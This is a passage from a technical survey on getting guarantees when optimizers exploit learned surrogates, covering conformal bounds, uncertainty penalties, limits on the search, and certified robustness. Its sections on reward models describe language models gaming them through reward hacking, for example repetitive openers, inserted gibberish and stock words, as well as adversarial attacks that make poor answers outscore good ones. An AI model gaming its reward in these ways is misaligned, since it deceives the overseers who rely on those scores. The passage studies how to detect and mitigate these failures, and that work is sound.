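A very large $\tau$ gives the mean, and a $\tau$ near zero gives the minimum. For large $\tau$, the first two terms of the expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. For the five predictions 98, 100, 100, 101 and 101, the mean is 100, the full formula with $\tau=1$ gives 99.3, and the minimum is 98. If the true reward is 80, all three are far too high. The full formula never goes below the minimum, so it is unsound wherever every member's prediction is too high. Subtracting $\beta$ standard deviations from the mean can give a lower value, but reaching 80 here would take a $\beta$ of about 18, which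 can't be determined from the predictions alone.

### The cost of a large multiplier

With a large enough $\beta$, the penalty is sound at every input with some reported uncertainty, but the optimizer then just picks the input with the least uncertainty. The argument that limited the loss in MOPO's theorem applies here too. If $|q(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta u(x)$ holds everywhere and $x^*$ is the best input, then

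$$q(\hat x)\ge q(x^*)-2\beta u(x^*).$$

This limit depends on the uncertainty at the best input, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also shows, so it is weak if the data contain little information about that input. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cautious policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value might be high.

Suppose a familiar design has a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and a new one has a predicted value of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. With $\beta=2$, the new design has the higher lower bound, 6 against 4.8. With $\beta=4.5$, the multiplier for 1,000 candidates, the familiar design has the higher one, 4.55 against 3.5. The intervals at that multiplier run from 4.55 to 5.45 for the familiar design and from 3.5 to 12.5 for the new one. If the true values lie within them, the new design can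 fall short of the familiar one by at most about 2, while the familiar one can fall short of the new one by about 8. Someone who wants to limit regret would therefore choose the new design, so whether to maximize a lower bound depends on which mistakes matter.

### Tuning without the truth

Held-out data can show which multiplier gives the right coverage on typical inputs, but not on the inputs the optimizer will select. Trial searches give better evidence about those inputs if someone measures the results, but a multiplier that works at one search strength may fail at another. In the example with one bad input in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that twenty trial searches of 100 inputs each would all miss the bad inputs, while a later search of 100,000 would almost certainly find one.

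Researchers usually tune the multiplier using true results on a benchmark. Lu and colleagues used an automated search to tune the penalty together with the number of models and the length of simulated runs. The best settings were very different from the hand-tuned ones in earlier work, and much longer runs with larger penalties typically improved performance. In Yu, Wu and Block's experiment, the best of six weightings on GSM8K gave the penalty a weight of 0.8 and the reward model the rest, but on the other two problem sets the penalty did better alone. Identifying the best weighting for each set required the solutions to its problems.

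For SafeOpt, even a trial is a problem, because an unsafe setting can damage the machine that the multiplier is meant to protect.

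## What must be added to get a guarantee at the chosen inputs, and what does it cost?

The members' predictions alone cannot reveal an error that all members share, so a guarantee also needs knowledge of how the optimizer picks its inputs, measurements of the true outcome, a limit on the search, or an assumption about the true function. Most of these requirements become more demanding as the search gets stronger.

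### Weighting the data by how the optimizer chooses

Split conformal prediction sets its intervals using a percentile of held-out errors. This works because the error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to have any rank among them. Inputs chosen by an optimizer come from a different distribution, so their errors tend to rank higher.

A designer who knows both distributions can correct for this. Each held-out input $x$ gets the weight

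$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ under the optimizer}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in the data}},$$

so an input that the optimizer proposes three times as often as it occurs in the data counts three times. The designer then takes the percentile of the weighted errors. The new input also has a weight, and because its error is unknown, the method treats that error as infinite.

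*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this to feedback covariate shift, where the optimizer's distribution depends on the training data. With plenty of data, one can train the model on one part, treat it as fixed, and weight the errors on the rest. With little data, the method tests each possible outcome $y$ for the new input. It adds the pair $(x_{\text{new}},y)$ to the dataset, leaves out each original point in turn, refits the model, and recomputes the error and weight of the point left out. It keeps $y$ in the interval if the new point's error is not unusually large among the weighted errors. In general, this requires $n+1$ fits for every value of $y$, but for ridge regression and Gaussian processes $n+1$ fits cover all values.

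The resulting intervals have the promised coverage for any model and any number of data points. With an ensemble, dividing each error by the members' disagreement at that input makes the intervals wider where the members disagree more. The guarantee requires that the designer know the weights and that the data's source be able to produce every input the optimizer might choose. The designer can compute the weights exactly if the design program samples from an explicit formula. For gradient search, the designer can estimate the distribution of chosen inputs by running the search many times.

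Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins, using a dataset with measurements for all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations. They trained ridge regression on 96 to 384 of these and sampled designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness and $\lambda$ sets the search strength. For blue fluorescence, the 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, and at most 92.4%. But with the strongest search and 192 or fewer training proteins, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the dataset. For red fluorescence, raising $\lambda$ above 2 kept increasing the predicted brightness, but the intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of a known parent protein. A designer could use this trade-off to choose $\lambda$.

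They also tested a neural network trained on more than seven million variants of a viral shell protein. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at all seven search strengths, but at the strongest, more than 17% of the designs received an infinite interval.

### When the bound becomes empty

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, shows where the infinite intervals come from. The method gives each candidate $x^*$ the lower bound

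$$\mu(x^*)-q\,\sigma(x^*),$$

where $\sigma$ is any estimate of uncertainty. This has the same form as an uncertainty penalty, except that the multiplier $q$ is the weighted percentile of $(\mu(x_i)-y_i)/\sigma(x_i)$ over $m$ calibration measurements. The candidate's own share of the total weight is

$$\frac{w(x^*)}{\sum_{i=1}^m w(x_i)+w(x^*)}.$$

If this share exceeds the permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the percentile falls on the unknown error, which counts as infinite, so $q$ is infinite and the bound rules nothing out. The weights average 1 over the data, so at 90% confidence this happens when $w(x^*)$ exceeds roughly $m/9$.

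This limit can be translated into search strength. Suppose a designer draws $K$ inputs from the data's source and keeps the one that a fixed surrogate scores highest. If a fraction $F$ of all inputs score lower than $x$, then $w(x)=KF^{K-1}$. With 1,000 calibration measurements, the results are roughly as follows:

| Candidates compared | Searches that end with an empty 90% bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
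| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The number of measurements has to grow in proportion to $K$ for the bound to stay informative. For Gaussian errors of known size, a multiplier that grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$ was enough. The requirement is stricter here because the bound must hold for errors of any size or shape.

In Choi's synthetic test, an optimizer proposed 300 candidates in each of 40 runs. The surrogate predicted that all of them would exceed the target, but only 41% did. Conformal bounds with a nominal coverage of 90% covered the true value 41.6% of the time when they ignored the shift, and 99.0% when they were weighted to correct for it. The weighted bounds certified 16.7% of the candidates as above the target, and 0.4% of those were actually below it. At a nominal level of 95%, they certified 0.3% of the candidates.

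The test conditions were favorable. Choi wrote the surrogate's errors and uncertainties as formulas, and made the uncertainty larger where the surrogate was most wrong. The weights used the optimizer's true settings, because estimating them made most of the bounds empty. The candidates lay between 1.55 and 3.0, but the training inputs ended at 1.5. If the calibration data ended there too, the weights do not exist and the theorem does not apply, so the good coverage would be specific to this example.

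The guarantee also applies to one random draw from the optimizer's distribution rather than to all 300 candidates simultaneously, so up to 30 of the 300 bounds may fail on average. The method certified about 50 candidates per run, and all 30 failures could be among them without violating the theorem, since candidates whose bounds are too high are more likely to be certified. Choi suggests combining the method with a procedure by Jin and Candès that limits the expected share of certifications that are false.

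*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weighting to many rounds of design and measurement. The intervals are again informative only if the program restricts how far each round moves from the earlier data.

### Measuring the outcome

The most direct way to test a bound at optimizer-selected inputs is to run the search and measure what it finds. If the true value exceeds the reported lower bound in all of 59 independent searches, one can be 95% confident that the bound holds at least 95% of the time, since $0.95^{59}\approx0.049$. This requires no assumption about the surrogate or its errors. However, the result applies only to the same kind of search at the same strength, and each repetition needs a new measurement and either a new problem or a newly trained surrogate.

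For the quality of a text there may be no exact measurement. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two outside judges, which they call anchors. Their certificate takes two answers to each of $m$ prompts. For each anchor, one computes how much the ensemble's apparent error differs between the two answers, which removes any offset common to the whole prompt. Call these differences $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$. The variance estimate is

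$$\hat v=\frac1{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}.$$

It includes the shared error, provided that the anchors' own errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error. To allow for chance, Afrin and Shihab add $C_1C_2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest possible differences. If $v$ is the resulting upper limit on the variance and $c$ the largest possible error, then with high probability the best-scoring of $K$ candidates is overrated by at most

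$$\sqrt{2v\log(K/\delta)}+\frac c3\log(K/\delta),$$

apart from a constant offset for the prompt. Unlike their earlier bound, this one does not assume Gaussian-like tails.

A test of the certificate on grade-school mathematics used the known solutions as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for chance was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rules and search strengths, the certificate was valid but uninformative, because it only limited the error to its full possible range of 2. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimated variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

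Even 100,000 pairs would not make this certificate useful for 32 candidates, because the second term alone is 4.8 when $c=2$ and $\delta=0.025$. A sharper formula could not solve the problem either. The variance could be 0.017 with one answer in 235 overrated by the full 2 points, and 32 independent answers would include at least one of these 13% of the time.

Measurements can also continue during use. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) considers a stream of $T$ inputs, where the program can measure an input's true outcome instead of predicting it. Measuring a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of the outcomes, which is 100 for a thousand inputs and 10,000 for a million, keeps the expected coverage within a constant times $T^{-1/3}$ of the target. The method also controlled coverage in tests on safety prompts that an adversary had rewritten.

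### Retraining on what the search finds

A designer can also add the inputs that fooled the surrogate to its training data and search again. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this loop. They train a language model to write answers that maximize

$$R_1-\lambda R_2,$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ the score from a second one, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. The answers must also get a higher $R_1$ than ordinary answers do on average. When human judges compared the results with ordinary answers, the attack had succeeded in 100% of cases for one leading reward model and in 83% and 79% for two others. One of the reward models gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

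Each round added about 1,000 answers found by the attack to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the new reward model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

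The procedure treats an answer as bad because the second reward model gives it a low score, and no person labeled the new pairs. All its information comes from the reward models, so it cannot correct an error that both share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss bad answers that every reward model rates highly.

Robustness to one kind of search also carries over poorly to others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on a mixture of attacks, then edited rejected answers until they outscored the preferred ones.

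| Attack on the reward model | Success without adversarial training | Success with combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as swapped letters or words | 93% | 63% |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% |

The third attack, which was not part of the training, still nearly always succeeded, although it needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps and warn that smaller limits make reward models look more robust than they are. The training still helped in practice. Language models optimized against the robust reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model rated their answers slightly higher.

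Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested more directly whether retraining closes the gap. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model against reward models for clinical counseling and story writing. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". They then retrained a reward model on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the exploits they had found. Further optimization against the retrained model still produced exploits, most of them new.

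The paper's own method, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 answers, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for at most one new flaw. A smaller language model then checks every answer for the penalized flaws. On a counseling benchmark, Dynalize's final score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 for training on the reward model alone. On a writing benchmark, it was 60.5, compared with 54.8. Both Dynalize scores were still slightly below their peaks during training, 3.92 and 62.1.

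So far, these loops have delayed exploitation and moved it to new errors, but have not ended it. Even if one attack fails after retraining, a stronger or different search may still find errors. The errors a loop can correct also depend on the source of its corrections. PETS retrains on the states that the robot actually reached, so it can correct errors that all its networks share. A loop that relies on other learned judges can only correct errors that those judges do not make. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that training an evaluator and a language model together can entrench the errors they share, unless outside preferences or a strong adversary keep correcting them.

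### Limiting the search

A designer who trusts an existing way of proposing inputs can limit how far the optimizer departs from it. Let $\pi_0$ be the trusted policy and $p_0$ the probability that it produces a bad input. If the new policy $\pi$ makes no input more than $B$ times as likely as $\pi_0$ does, then

$$\mathbb P_\pi(\text{bad})=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is bad}\}\right]\le B\,p_0.$$

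Here $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a bad input and 0 otherwise. This bound uses no uncertainty estimate and holds even when every ensemble member makes the same error. In the earlier example, where one input in 10,000 was bad and scored above all the others, a cap of 100 limits the probability of choosing a bad input to at most 1%.

The cap also limits the gains, because the new policy can at best concentrate on the top $1/B$ of what the trusted policy proposes. If true values follow a standard Gaussian, the new policy's average true value cannot exceed 2.7 with a cap of 100, or 4.0 with a cap of 10,000. But with a cap of 10,000, the example's safety bound reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing.

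Limits on the KL divergence, common in reinforcement learning, are much weaker in this respect. In the same example, picking the best of 134 inputs gives a divergence of 3.9 and a 1.3% chance of a bad input, but a policy that chooses bad inputs half the time can have the same divergence. This is because the limit restricts only the average change in log probability, so a policy can stay within it while making a few very unlikely inputs much more likely.

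$p_0$ is usually unknown, so the cap has to be set from data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) records the trusted policy's actions and outcomes and reweights them to estimate the risk at every cap. It then starts from the most cautious cap and loosens it only as long as every estimate along the way, with a safety margin, stays within the permitted risk. Taking the loosest cap that looks safe would favor caps whose risk the data happen to understate. For the same reason, conformal intervals that are valid for a fixed policy lose their guarantee when a designer uses them to choose the policy. The guarantee limits the expected loss and requires a trusted policy that is already safe enough, a bounded loss, and a procedure whose result does not depend too much on single data points. In the paper's experiments on designing biological sequences, moderate limits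 on risk could also improve the results, because fewer tests went to designs that could not work.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration datasets. The risk may exceed the limit with a designer's particular dataset.

Conservative training is a softer restriction that leaves the search free but lowers the surrogate's scores away from the data. The conservative objective models of Trabucco and colleagues lower the scores of designs that an optimizer finds during training. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative, SPADE, that uses distance from the data. SPADE trains a diffusion model, which generates possible scores for a design by removing noise step by step. Let $d$ be the logarithm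 of the distance to the $k$-th nearest recorded design. Training penalizes the network if its mean prediction exceeds the average score of the neighbors by more than $0.02d$, or if its standard deviation is less than $0.02+0.005d$. An evolutionary search then maximizes the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

SPADE set new best results on Design-Bench, but it offers no guarantee for the designs it finds. The training loss applies the two conditions only to recorded designs, and the network has to generalize them to new ones. Even if it did so perfectly, the conditions permit a mean that rises with distance four times as fast as the standard deviation they require. The highest penalized score they allow, relative to the neighbors' average, therefore falls with distance only if the penalty's multiplier is above 4. Yang and colleagues prove that their adjustment is approximately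 equivalent to preferring designs in dense regions of the data, but they present this as motivation, not as a justification of the full algorithm.

Distance from the data is also an imperfect measure of risk. A limit on distance rules out distant designs that may be excellent, and it does not reliably exclude bad designs very close to the data, where a small change can ruin a good one. Internal consistency checks, such as the round-trip check for plans, can let a search go further from the data, but they rely on another learned network.

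### Proofs about the network

For small changes to an input, a computer can prove how far a network's prediction may move. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, did this for Bayesian networks using *interval bound propagation*. The calculation starts with a box that contains every permitted input, described by a center $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for each coordinate. A layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

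$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the activation function to both ends of each interval gives the box for the next layer. For each network sampled from the approximate posterior, the last box limits how low the probability of the correct class can go. If that class is certain to win after averaging, no adversarial example exists within the original box.

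Wicker and colleagues also used these bounds during training by replacing part of the ordinary likelihood with the worst-case likelihood inside the box. The table shows the best certified accuracy, the share of test images that the Bayesian network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
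| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 75% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1/255 | 50% |

These results hold for every attack within the box, unlike the defenses that failed against stronger attacks. But the boxes are small, allowing a change of only one brightness level for photographs, whereas a designer's search may cover the whole input space. The models are also small image classifiers, and all the experiments ran on a single graphics card.

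Interval propagation gives looser bounds as boxes and networks grow, because it ignores how units depend on one another. If one unit outputs $x$ and another $-x$, their sum is always zero, but for $x$ between −1 and 1, interval propagation only shows that the sum lies between −2 and 2. Computing the exact worst case for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for all large networks.

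A tighter calculation would still describe only the network. In the dose example, the surrogate is the line $0.995t$. It provably predicts between 0.975 and 0.995 for every dose from 0.98 to 1, yet the true outcome at a dose of 1 is zero. Certificates for images support a claim about the world only because people already know the correct label of each test image and assume that small changes do not alter it.

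A designer can make a similar assumption by limiting how fast the true value changes. If the true value of a measured design $x_0$ is $q(x_0)$, and the true value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then every design $x$ satisfies

$$q(x)\ge q(x_0)-L\,\|x-x_0\|.$$

This bound holds at whatever design the optimizer picks. It uses no property of the surrogate, which only determines where to search. However, it cannot exceed the best measured value, so it can show that a new design is acceptable but not that it is an improvement.
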